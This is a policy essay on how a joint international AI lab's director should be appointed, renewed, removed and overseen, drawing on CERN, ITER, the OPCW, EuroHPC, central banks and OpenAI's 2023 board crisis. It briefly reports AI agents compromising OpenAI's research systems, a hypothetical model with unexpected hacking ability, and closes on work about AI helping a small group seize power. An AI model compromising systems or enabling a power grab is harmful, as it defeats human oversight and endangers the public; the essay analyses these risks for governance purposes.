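The Mission Alignment Board would check that the lab was keeping to its purpose. It would audit the most strategic parts of the lab's work independently of management and publish some of its findings. Governments would choose the first members, who would later propose their own successors for the governments to approve. Members might tend to pick people who agreed with them. Staggered terms would make it harder for governments to replace the whole board after an unwelcome audit.

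The same board would draft a Responsible Governance Plan, setting out in advance how oversight should tighten as AI improves. For instance, the lab might require security clearances for many more staff once its models reached a certain level of ability. One passage in CFG's proposal requires both the governments' board and the Executive Director to approve the plan, but a later one mentions only the governments' board. The founders should leave approval to the governments' board alone, because requiring the director's consent would let the director veto new checks on the director.

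The other body, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would advise governments and the leadership on whether to scale up a programme or release a model. It would also help the leadership write a Safety and Security Framework, which would set the precautions a model needs once its abilities pass certain thresholds. Governments would have the final say on the framework.

CFG gives this second board two conflicting roles. The board would share responsibility with the Director of Security for making sure staff followed the framework day to day, and it would also audit whether they did. If security failed, the board would be investigating a failure it was partly responsible for. The Executive Director could also dismiss the Director of Security, who might then hesitate to report a problem that embarrassed the leadership.

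The experts would also need access to the lab's work. CFG wants them to have "sufficient visibility" into the lab's activities, but doesn't specify whether they could see raw test results or run their own tests on unreleased models. If they couldn't, the director's staff would still be choosing what the experts saw.

### A training run that goes too well

CFG would leave day-to-day decisions to the leadership and reserve "high-stakes strategic matters" for governments. This division is easy to apply to hiring an engineer or admitting a new member state, but harder when a routine project becomes a high-stakes one.

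Suppose the lab is training a model to help design batteries. The run is on schedule and within its budget. Halfway through, tests show that the model is also far better at breaking into computer networks than anyone expected. The lab now faces several decisions, which CFG's rules would probably divide like this:

| Decision | Who would probably make it | Why that is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to finish the run | The leadership | It needs no more money, but finishing could make the model more dangerous |
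| Whether to move the work to a higher security tier | The leadership | Some countries could lose access |
| Whether staff may use the model inside the lab | The leadership | The model could do harm without ever leaving the lab |
| Whether to release or license it | The governments' board | The board might not hear of the problem until after the other decisions |

The governments can intervene in "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" that the Scaling and Deployment Board proposes. Finishing a training run already under way may not count as a new decision to scale up. "Dissemination" suggests sending a model outside the lab, so it may not cover internal use.

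The security decision could cause a diplomatic dispute, even though it looks technical. CFG would allow two kinds of membership. Full members would have access to high-security models, while partial members would pay less and be restricted to less sensitive work. By moving the battery model to the higher tier, the director would shut partial members out of a project they had helped to fund.

The director would also have a financial reason to carry on. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. If all €25 billion of data centres lost their value at that rate, each idle day would waste:

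€25 billion ÷ (4 × 365) = about €17 million

This figure is too high, because buildings last longer than chips and the lab could use the machines for other work. But a director who paused a very large run for a month would still have to explain a considerable loss.

There is a good argument for letting the director decide anyway. Government delegates could not assess the test results in a weekend, and they might stop a harmless run out of caution. The Safety and Security Framework could largely solve these problems, because governments would have approved its thresholds beforehand. CFG suggests that crossing a threshold might trigger closer monitoring or stronger protection against theft. It doesn't propose that crossing one should stop the run or require anyone to tell the governments immediately, and the next quarterly report could be almost three months away.

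### What the blueprint leaves open

CFG sets no term for the Executive Director and no limit on reappointment. Term length would matter because programmes last five to seven years. With a four-year term, governments would have to decide whether to reappoint the director before any programme had run its full course.

CFG also gives no grounds for replacing the director and no procedure for doing it. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Replacing the director is presumably one of them, but CFG does not list it as such or set the threshold. Each country's votes would depend partly on its investment, according to a formula that the founders would have to negotiate. A simple one would be:

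vote share = ½ × (1 ÷ number of members) + ½ × share of contributions

If the lab had 30 members and three of them each paid 20% of the costs, each of those three would have 11.7% of the votes under this formula, or 35% together. If dismissal took two thirds of the votes, the three could keep a director in office against the wishes of the other 27. With one vote per country, it would take 11 members to block a dismissal. A sensible director under this formula would therefore give far more attention to those three governments than to the rest.

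CFG wrote the plan after five months of research and calls it a starting point, so these gaps are understandable. But Bustani's case showed the risk of leaving the director's removal out of the founding rules.

### The director of an EU Joint Undertaking

The lab's legal form could fill some of the gaps. CFG favours a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create by regulation to run research programmes with governments and companies. CFG had The Good Lobby, a non-profit, compare six existing models, including CERN's. The Good Lobby found a Joint Undertaking to be the best option, partly because it is quick to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for European researchers, began operating ten months after it was proposed.

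The statutes that the European Union adopted for EuroHPC in 2021 are much more precise about the director than CFG is:

| | CFG's blueprint | EuroHPC's statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | No procedure | The Commission proposes a list |
| Appointment | The governments' board | The Governing Board, from the Commission's list |
| Term | Not set | Four years, with one extension of up to four |
| Dismissal | The governments' board, by an unspecified majority | The Governing Board, if the Commission proposes it |
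| Grounds for dismissal | None given | None given |
| Power over staff | The Executive Director hires and dismisses the leadership | The Governing Board has the power to appoint staff, and can delegate it |

EuroHPC's director depends heavily on the Commission. The Commission represents the EU on the Governing Board, where it casts half of all the votes as a block. The board can appoint or dismiss the director, or extend the director's term, only with the Commission's vote and at least half of the participating states' votes. The Commission can therefore protect a director whom every participating state wants to dismiss. It can also end a director's tenure after four years by not proposing an extension.

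Under the European Union's statutes, the Commission may also put one of its own officials in charge whenever the post is vacant. If the states rejected all its candidates, that official could run EuroHPC in the meantime, so the Commission might feel little pressure to propose better ones.

This differs greatly from CFG's plan, in which the Commission might have a single seat and a tie-breaking vote. The founders could write different statutes, since CFG notes that the boards of Joint Undertakings vary a lot. But the Commission would normally draft those statutes, and it would have to give up powers it has at EuroHPC.

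The rules for countries outside the EU would also need to change. CFG wants the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada to be full members. Under EU statutes, non-EU states that take part in EuroHPC can vote on the director but not on which sites host its supercomputers. Under the same rule, non-EU members of an AI lab would have no vote on where to put its data centres.

EuroHPC's director also has less freedom than CFG's would. The statutes give the director "complete independence", but only within the powers they assign. The Governing Board approves each call for proposals and each list of projects to fund, and it is responsible for any task that the statutes don't give to someone else. An unforeseen problem would therefore tend to go to the board, whereas in CFG's lab it would tend to stay with the director, because the leadership would make all internal decisions.

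CFG blames EuroHPC's administrative troubles on unclear governance, so it wants the lab's rules to state exactly who hires whom. The evidence it cites for this diagnosis is weaker than its account suggests. According to the auditors' report that CFG quotes, EuroHPC had missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff, but it attributed this to having few administrators and to the shortage of specialists.

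In January 2026 the European Union amended the EuroHPC regulation without changing the rules on the director. The amendment covers AI gigafactories, large computing centres that groups of companies and other partners will run with public support. They will manage themselves, but a committee of the governments that provide the public funding and the Commission must approve certain decisions in advance:

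- access for organisations from outside the EU, if it might raise security concerns
- substantial changes to ownership, control or finances that affect the EU or its governments
- a significant change of strategic purpose

"Substantial" and "significant" are still open to argument, but a manager can at least see which subjects to ask about. A similar list would improve on CFG's general phrase about high-stakes matters. But it would not have covered the battery model, because neither the lab's ownership nor its purpose had changed, so an AI lab's list would also have to include what its models can do.

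### RAISE, an institute without a director

The EU has not built the lab that CFG proposed. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. According to Science|Business's *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), the Commission intends to keep that promise with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it launched in November 2025. RAISE connects existing researchers and facilities and will not create a new physical institute.

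The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute" that will pool computing power, data, researchers and funding. RAISE is meant to support AI research and help scientists in other fields use AI. Its pilot has €108 million, about a third of one per cent of what CFG wanted.

RAISE appears to have no director. The European Commission plans to give scientists, member states and companies a part in its governance, but has left the details for later. For now, RAISE has a secretariat and a commitment to an academic advisory board. The European Science Foundation hosts the secretariat and also leads SCIANCE, a project in which a group of 13 organisations is helping to develop RAISE. The project has a budget of about €3 million and runs until 2028, according to the foundation's *SCIANCE project kicks off*.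 OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) reports that the project held its first official meeting in January 2026.

The Foundation may be the closest thing RAISE has to a head, but its job is to coordinate. The Commission began looking for advisory board members only in June 2026, and RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

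In October, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and several others pledged to support RAISE. Such pledges can include computing capacity, AI models, data and training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Mistral also agreed to build a large physics model with CERN itself. These contributions could be very useful to scientists, but a director would have little control over them because the companies decide what to offer.

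Critics quickly pointed out how little structure RAISE had. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told Science|Business that he had sat through three sessions about it and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He thought the EU was investing 10 to 100 times too little in AI. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Much of the money might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029.

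Others were more positive. Kurt Deketelaere, who leads a group of research universities, called the plan "quite visionary" but wanted sustained funding. Jørgensen agreed that Europe needed closer coordination, and pointed out that some fields lack data while others lack computing power or people. A network may suit those needs better than one large laboratory. It is much less suited to training a frontier model, which requires someone with the authority to commit a great deal of computing power to one project.

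The EFAI lab, launched in December 2026, is closer to what CFG had in mind, but its starting budget is only about 3% of the sum in CFG's blueprint.

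## How appointment, renewal and removal rules shape loyalty

None of these organisations' founding treaties prevents a director from serving a second term, and only one limits dismissal to stated causes. The table compares their rules with those of the two AI proposals and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body.

| Organisation | Who appoints, and by what majority | Term | Renewal | Who removes, and by what majority | Grounds for removal |
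|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Council, two thirds of all members | "A defined period", usually five years | No limit stated | Council, two thirds of all members | None needed |
| ESA | Council, two thirds of all members | "A defined period", by custom four years | By custom, up to twice | Council, two thirds of all members | None needed |
| ITER | Council, unanimously | Five years | Once, for up to five years | Council, unanimously | None needed |
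| IAEA | Board of Governors, by practice two thirds of those voting; General Conference approves | Four years | No limit | No clause | No clause |
| OPCW | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation; two thirds of those voting if there is no consensus | Four years | Once | No clause; in 2002 the Conference, by two thirds of those voting | No clause; a tribunal rejected "lack of confidence" |
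| Intelsat, 1964 | The treaty named Comsat | Until a new treaty | Not set | The members, by agreeing on a new treaty | None needed |
| Intelsat, 1971 | Board of Governors, by weighted vote; Assembly confirms | Not set | Not set | Board of Governors alone, by weighted vote | "For cause", undefined |
| EuroHPC | Governing Board, from the Commission's list; needs the Commission's vote and half the states' votes | Four years | Once, for up to four years | Governing Board, by the same majority, if the Commission proposes it | None needed |
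| CFG's blueprint | Board of member representatives, majority not set | Not set | Not set | The same board, majority not set | "If necessary" |
| Forethought's draft | No director; the board chooses a contractor by two thirds of weighted votes | Not set | Not set | Board, majority unclear | None given |

CERN's convention lets the council dismiss a director-general "by the same majority" that it needs to appoint one, and the rules at ESA and ITER work the same way. A director therefore needs the support of that majority to be reappointed, but can stay in office during a term unless a majority of the same size votes for dismissal.

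### Votes in a lab of nine states

Suppose nine states found a joint AI lab and each has one vote. If a decision needs *q* votes, then:

blocking minority = 9 − *q* + 1

Under a two-thirds rule, six states can appoint a director and any four can block a dismissal. Under unanimity, one state can block either.

To survive a dismissal vote, a director needs only a blocking minority. To win another term, he or she needs all *q* votes:

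| Rule for both decisions | Governments needed to survive a dismissal vote | Governments needed for another term |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 7 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 9 |

A stricter voting rule makes a director harder to remove during the term but also harder to reappoint at the end of it. ITER's unanimity rule is the extreme case.

These figures hold only if the rule counts all members. If it counts only members who vote, and three of the nine abstain, four votes are enough to dismiss a director. The OPCW's members removed Bustani under a rule that excluded abstentions.

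If votes are weighted and a simple majority decides, a state with 52% of the votes in a lab of nine members can appoint, renew and dismiss the director alone, and the other eight can do none of these things without it. If the founders also required at least five states to agree, the largest member could no longer choose a director by itself, but it could still protect one whom all the others wanted to dismiss. To prevent that, the founders could copy Intelsat's 1971 rule, which let nearly all the Governors act together however few votes they held. Under a similar rule, any eight of the nine states might be able to dismiss the director.

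### Why the thresholds should differ

A high threshold for appointment mainly causes delay, since a council that cannot agree on a new director can appoint an acting one and keep looking. It also makes the director less dependent on any one government, because several must support the appointment. A threshold of two thirds of all members seems about right, as unanimity could lead to the same bargaining as at ITER.

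If the founders allow renewal, it should require fewer votes than appointment. By then the council knows the director's work, and a high threshold lets a few dissatisfied governments end a successful tenure. On a council of nine, if renewal took a simple majority and dismissal took two thirds, a director would need the support of four governments to avoid dismissal and five to be renewed. The director would then have less reason to do favours for the most reluctant members.

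When the council votes on removal, it can err by keeping a director who has done something dangerous or by dismissing one who has merely annoyed important members. Requiring a large majority makes wrongful dismissal less likely, but it also makes a dangerous director harder to remove. If an independent panel has already found that the director broke a stated rule, the council has less need of a large majority to prevent abuse, and five votes out of nine should be enough. Any state that allegedly benefited from the breach, for instance by obtaining model weights, should not vote.

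Voting thresholds affect how many governments a director must please, but they don't explain why a director might favour a particular one. There are at least five possible reasons for that.

### Gratitude for the appointment

A director may feel indebted to the government that campaigned for him or her, even if that government has no further power over the post. Some heads of international organisations seem to benefit their own countries. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, the number of professional staff from a country grew about four percentage points a year faster when one of its nationals was head or deputy head. Those countries also tended to give the agencies more money, which may explain part of the difference.

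Open selection would weaken this tie. The lab would advertise the post and independent experts would draw up a shortlist, so candidates would not need a government's backing to get on it. In *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations*, Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa (2022) coded the rules of 18 organisations from 1980 to 2015, including the UN, the European Commission and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, and found only one case of open recruitment. Four of the organisations rotated the post among their members, and five usually chose people from the leading states of their region for at least part of the period.

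Open selection makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad choice. If the director fails, each government can blame the experts who wrote the shortlist.

Governments may also try harder to control an appointment if they know they will have little control afterwards. The best evidence comes from central banks, which many governments have made legally independent since the 1980s so that politicians cannot cut interest rates to win elections. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2023) examined 316 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They scored each governor's independence from the government from 0 to 1, using career histories, international press coverage and a survey answered by 289 academic economists.

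Central bank governors were no more independent in countries with stronger legal protection, even when legal reforms dealt specifically with appointment, terms and dismissal. Stronger protection for governors went with more political appointments where central banks also had more control over policy or their own finances and were less open about their work. Ioannidou and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of influence turn to another. The effect was smaller in countries under outside pressure, such as those preparing to join the EU.

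These are correlations, although they held up in checks for measurement error. They suggest that founders who give a director strong protection once appointed should expect a harder fight over who gets the job. A joint lab has one advantage here, because a government in a lab of nine would have to persuade five others to appoint a loyalist, whereas a president can often pick a loyal central banker almost alone.

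### The hope of another term

A single non-renewable term removes this hope. The European Court of Human Rights, where each member state has one judge, is a good test of the idea. Until 2010, judges could seek reappointment and needed their own government to nominate them again. A reform that year introduced a single nine-year term and ended reappointment even for judges already on the court. They then became less likely to vote in favour of the states that had nominated them.

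Judges' separate opinions, in which they explain their own views of a case, also changed after the reform. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that judges wrote more of these opinions, with more criticising the judge's own state and fewer defending it.

This evidence is fairly strong because the rule changed on a known date while much else about the court stayed the same. But a judge who wanted to stay had to please one particular government, while a director under a two-thirds rule can be reappointed without the votes of a few member states. The finding therefore applies best to a lab where any single member can block an extension.

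Hermansen and Naurin argue in *Shaping the bench* that governments use renewable terms mainly to keep the judges whose ideology and likely influence will serve them best in future, and not, as is usually thought, to punish or reward judges. If so, ending renewal also deprives governments of a way to keep good people. But judges who know that governments are watching for signs of their views may still change how they decide, so renewable terms could still do harm.

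Refusing an expected renewal can be a way of dismissing someone. For two decades, India's central bank governors had received a two-year extension after their first three years. In 2016 Raghuram Rajan left without one after a series of public attacks. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, classify his departure as politically motivated.

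The drawback of a single term is that near its end the council has little left to offer the director, who may stop listening. The council also has to give up a good director, and may have to keep a mediocre one for longer. A seven-year term would be long enough for one of the research programmes in CFG's plan, but AI can change a great deal in that time. There is also little experience with single terms of that length. None of the 18 organisations that Takahashi and colleagues studied had a set term that averaged more than five years, and 12 allowed reappointment for at least part of the period.

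Founders who keep renewable terms for the director-general could at least hold the renewal vote by secret ballot, as CERN does. A government that cannot prove how it voted will find it harder to trade its vote for a favour. But its own parliament and public will not know how it voted either.

### The fear of dismissal

A director whom the council can dismiss only for cause has less to fear from disagreeing with it. But the rule also protects a director who is honest and careful but bad at the job. The founders could make repeated failure to meet agreed targets a ground for dismissal, though sensible targets are hard to set in a research lab, and a hostile council could set impossible ones.

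Legal protection has often failed to keep central bank governors in office. Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They read news reports to decide whether politics explained the old governor's exit or the new one's appointment, and concluded that it did in 50 cases, or 38%. The share was 48% in emerging economies and 13% in advanced ones. Governors who left in these political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. A country's share of political changes was almost unrelated to its central bank's legal independence.

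Such changes could have lasting effects, depending on who took over. When the new central bank governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, forecasters' long-term expectations of inflation rose by one percentage point more over two years than in comparable cases, but they did not rise when the new governor was orthodox. A lab's founders should therefore pay as much attention to the choice of successor as to the dismissal.

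These figures combine forced exits with the appointment of allies, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of dismissal matters by itself. Some central bank governors with short tenures may also have been rightly held accountable for doing the job badly. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the post.

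Governments also put pressure on governors without replacing them. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, found that between 4.5% and 6.9% of central banks, depending on the region, faced political pressure in an average quarter. That is roughly one quarter of pressure per five-year term on average, although some countries, such as Turkey and Argentina, had far more.

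### The next job

A director limited to a single term cannot be reappointed but will probably need another job. Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments can reward loyal judges with other posts even if they cannot reappoint them. In a report on the judges' independence, PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, considered what happens to them after they leave the court. Grossi's campaign to lead the UN while still running the IAEA raised the same problem.

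The director of an AI lab might get the best job offers from companies. A director who expected to join one could favor it when awarding contracts or sharing research results. The founders could bar the director from working for a member government or an AI company for two years after leaving, and pay a salary for that time. They could enforce the rule by withholding part of the pension from anyone who broke it. The member states could also promise in the treaty not to offer the director a job during those two years, since they can enforce a ban on themselves better than the lab can.

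These limits would put off some good candidates, especially younger ones. The council might then choose mostly from people close to retirement. They have little reason to worry about their reputation with future employers, so they may be less careful as directors.

### Dependence on one state's money

A director whom no government can easily dismiss may still need one government's money to pay the staff. CERN's convention has two partial remedies. The council can cap the share of a programme's costs that any member has to pay. A state also loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the total due from it for the current year and the year before.

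The cap could help a joint AI lab, but the lab would need a much faster penalty for late payment. Under CERN's rule, a government can withhold about two years of contributions and still vote on whether to keep the director. A lab with large electricity bills could run short of money within months. Its members could pay each year's contribution in advance and build up a reserve for another year.

Secure funding makes it harder for governments to stop a director they distrust. Withholding money is crude and favours the largest contributors, but a government can do it without winning a vote. If a director were about to act recklessly and the council could not agree on a response, even the smaller members might be glad that someone could cut off the funds. An emergency power to suspend the director would be a better safeguard, because it would not depend on who paid the most.

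### The shortage of research on directors

Much of this evidence comes from studies of judges and central bankers because researchers have rarely compared the heads of international organisations systematically. Takahashi and colleagues recorded the powers and backgrounds of 128 heads. Their data include who can propose the budget and whether a head can serve again, but not how members can remove a head. They chose organisations that deal with many subjects because governments seem more willing to give authority to the heads of technical bodies. Their sample includes none of the six organisations discussed here.

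An earlier version of *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations* (2025) found that organisations with more democratic members gave their heads more authority. The published version extends the data to 2020 and tests whether heads influence the adoption of liberal norms. Neither version tests whether a renewable term makes a head favour particular governments.

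*Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs* has a much larger sample, of 2,030 heads of 400 organisations between 1966 and 2019, but its subject is gender bias in appointments. In *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026) examined more than 1,600 senior appointments to the UN system and found that populist governments were more likely to send under-qualified people, but only if their countries were powerful. These appointees were mostly ambassadors, so the finding applies more to a lab's council than to its director. It still matters because a delegate chosen for loyalty may be poor at judging candidates for director or the results of safety tests.

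### Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

A council with a clear right to dismiss its director may still be unable to enforce the dismissal. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it. Four of the six board members supported the dismissal. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave few details, even to staff.

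Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power, but it learned of Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive only shortly before the public did. Within three days, it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Five days after losing the job, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

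The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its powers but that his conduct had not required it to remove him. The episode shows that a board with every formal power can still lose if the staff and the main supplier of computing power both side with the chief executive.

States that owned the computers and controlled the funds would have some advantages over OpenAI's board. Employees who walked out could not take the data centre with them, and the lab could keep paying its bills. International civil servants would also have no shares to protect. Many OpenAI employees were about to sell theirs in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and stood to lose a lot of money if the deal collapsed.

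But owning the computers would not stop the researchers from leaving. Large AI companies have their own computers and could hire a whole team in a few days, as Microsoft offered to do. A lab that lost most of its researchers would still have the model weights, but might not have enough people to train the next model or even run the current one safely.

Ownership of the computers also affects the director's loyalty. If each member keeps its own machines and lends the lab time on them, one member could offer a dismissed director a new laboratory, as Microsoft did. A member that supplied half of the computing power could make a very credible threat to do this. The lab should therefore own the machines, preferably in more than one country. Private funding could bring this problem back, so EFAI may be more exposed to it than a government-funded lab.

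The main funder doesn't always decide who stays in office, as ElBaradei's third term showed. A council that wants to dismiss a popular director needs reasons that the staff and the member states will believe. OpenAI's board could not persuade its own employees. An independent panel's published findings would give a joint lab's council a better chance. So would a deputy whom the researchers already trusted and who was ready to take over the same day.

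## Which decisions a joint AI lab should leave to its director

Dismissing a director doesn't undo what he or she has already done, such as giving away the model weights. The founders therefore also have to decide which choices the director may make alone and which need the council's approval first.

CERN's council approves the big accelerators and leaves decisions about experiments to scientists. An AI lab can't easily divide decisions this way, because a large training run can cost as much as an accelerator while its results are as uncertain as those of an experiment.

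### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the lab's decisions:

1. How quickly must somebody decide?
2. Can the lab undo the decision later?
3. Does it favour some member states over others?
4. Can the council judge whether it is right?

A choice that is urgent, reversible, neutral between members and highly technical should clearly go to the director. Most decisions meet only some of these criteria, and for those reversibility should count most, because the council can correct a reversible mistake at its next meeting. The council should approve any decision that can't be undone, even if that takes longer. When a decision is reversible but benefits some members more than others, the council can agree on a rule and let the director apply it.

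The council's lack of expertise is a weaker reason to leave a decision to the director. Delegates can't judge which data will produce a better model, and they don't need to. They also can't judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but for that they need advisers of their own.

A director can safely have much more power to restrict a model than to release one, because restrictions are easier to reverse. A lab can switch a model back on after a needless shutdown, but it can't recall weights it has published.

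| Decision | Urgent? | Reversible? | Favours some members? | Can the council judge it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | No | Mostly | Sometimes | Aims yes, projects no | Council sets aims, director picks projects |
| Computing time | Often | Yes | Often | A formula, yes | Director, by the council's formula |
| Hiring | Fairly | Mostly | If posts are reserved | Rarely | Director |
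| Publication | Rarely | No | Sometimes | With advice | Director, except for sensitive results |
| A much larger training run | No | Partly | Sometimes | Cost yes, risk with advice | Council |
| The model's intended values | No | Until deployment | Possibly | Yes | Council, on the director's draft |
| Deployment | Sometimes | Partly | Often | With advice | Council for new abilities, director for the rest |
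| Release of weights | No | No | Possibly | With advice | Council, by a large majority |
| Response to a security incident | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Afterwards | Director, for a limited time |

### Applying the tests

The council should decide what the lab is for and roughly how much of its money goes to each aim. The director should choose the individual projects, since a bad project wastes some time and money but the lab can drop it. The director should also allocate computing time, as long as a published formula protects members whose projects don't interest the director.

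A council that restricts one project's computing should also decide how the freed computers may be used, because otherwise the director will decide. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI limited work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the following week, Astra-class models' share of the processors used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, fell by 59%. But researchers moved processors to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

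ITER's history shows why the director should control hiring. The head of security is a partial exception. The director should choose that person but need the council's consent to dismiss them, so that they do not lose the job for reporting an embarrassing breach.

The director can reasonably publish most research and refer to a committee anything that would make models much more capable. Publication can't be undone, and a useful method can help rivals or criminals as much as member states. But the director should have no control over findings about the lab's own safety.

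A much larger training run needs a definition that people can check. Forethought's draft treaty requires its members to get approval for any run of their own above 10²⁷ operations, a number the project could later change as methods improve. The same sort of limit could work inside a joint lab, but the right number depends on the lab. Governments have promised EFAI 100 million processor-hours a year. If each processor manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for a common AI chip of the past few years, a single run that used all those hours would reach:

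100 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about a seventh of Forethought's limit, so EFAI's council might never get a vote. It would work better to base the limit on the lab's own last run, for example at three times its size. The lab would probably start only one or two runs above that limit a year, so voting on them would take little of the council's time.

The model's intended values are the principles it should follow, such as whose instructions take priority and what it must refuse to do. Delegates can judge these better than they can judge almost anything else in the lab. But if nine governments each added a paragraph, the document could end up contradicting itself. The council could instead set a few firm limits at the start. It could then accept or reject the director's draft as a whole, as CERN's council does with senior appointments.

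Deploying a model should require a vote when it can do something important that earlier models could not. The director could approve an improved version with no new dangerous abilities without a vote. The rule must also cover use inside the lab, because a lab may use a new model for its own research long before anyone outside can use it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for every workday of human labour.

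### Council speed and AI speed

ITER's council meets twice a year and the IAEA's Board about five times. OpenAI made two major safety decisions 18 days apart in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it imposed the limits on Astra. Both dates fell between the IAEA Board's usual meetings in June and September.

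The technology also changes more between meetings than it used to. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At that pace, the six months between ITER-style meetings would contain about a year of progress at the old rate, with a range of 8 to 18 months.

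OpenAI writes that people at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. In a joint lab, council approval could easily be one of those bottlenecks. Waiting a month for approval mattered little when experiments took half a year, but it matters more if agents can do them in a few weeks.

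Still, most of the decisions that belong to a council are not urgent. A lab plans a very large training run months ahead, and it doesn't have to publish model weights within days. A council mainly needs to be able to meet at short notice when something happens. ITER's council called a special session about the Madia assessment, but three months after receiving it. A joint AI lab should be able to assemble its delegates within a week, by secure video link if necessary.

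### Committees, triggers and emergency powers

For decisions that must be made faster, the council can set up a small standing committee of delegates with security clearance who are always on call. Similarly, the non-profit that controls OpenAI oversees the company's safety decisions through a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce risks, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

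In a lab of nine states, the committee might have five members. It should be able to block or suspend the director's actions but not to approve anything irreversible, because five delegates could otherwise commit all nine governments. States without a seat should get the same papers and be able to call a full meeting. Membership should rotate, since delegates who talk to the director every week may come to share the director's views.

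A pre-agreed trigger saves even more time. The council decides beforehand which test results will lead to which precautions without a vote. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra worked roughly like this, because the company's safety rules already described a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI brought in the restrictions on 7 August based on preliminary evidence, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for that confirmation, Astra would have gone another 25 days without the extra security.

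But somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and reasonable experts can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director who wants to finish a project will tend to see a borderline result as a pass, so the trigger should take effect if either the director or the lab's independent testers think the model has reached the threshold.

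No list of triggers will cover every case, so the director also needs emergency powers that lapse unless the council confirms them. The director might have to tell the standing committee within 24 hours of using them and win a vote of the full council within 14 days. The 14-day limit would have been just long enough for OpenAI's two-week pause.

If the director has shut down a dangerous model and the council can't agree, an automatic lapse would turn it back on. The majority needed to confirm a decision should therefore depend on what the director has done. In a lab with nine members, four votes could be enough to keep a restriction on a model in place. It should take six to extend a power that the director doesn't normally have, such as moving the model weights to another country or cutting off a member's access.

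### The case for a strong director

One objection is that these arrangements would slow the lab down with too much procedure. ITER's members reserved many decisions for themselves and also made those decisions very hard to take. Governments that share in every decision also tend to divide the decisions among themselves. ESA's members send contracts to their own countries, and the IAEA's large members have come to expect certain senior posts. An AI lab run this way could become nine small national projects, none with enough computing power to train a leading model.

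A strong director can keep the programme coherent. Training a model involves thousands of connected choices about data, software and testing. If the member states compromise on each one, the resulting model may be worse than any member's first preference.

There is also a safety argument for letting the director pause development without the council's approval. Forethought wants its project to be far enough ahead of competitors to slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. When governments are impatient for results, a director who can act alone may be more willing to call that pause than a council whose delegates each have to explain the delay at home.

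These are good reasons to let the director run the lab and halt work there, but not to let the director decide alone who gets a powerful model or what it is for.

### AI that obeys the director

The main argument against a strong director comes from work on how AI could help a small group seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

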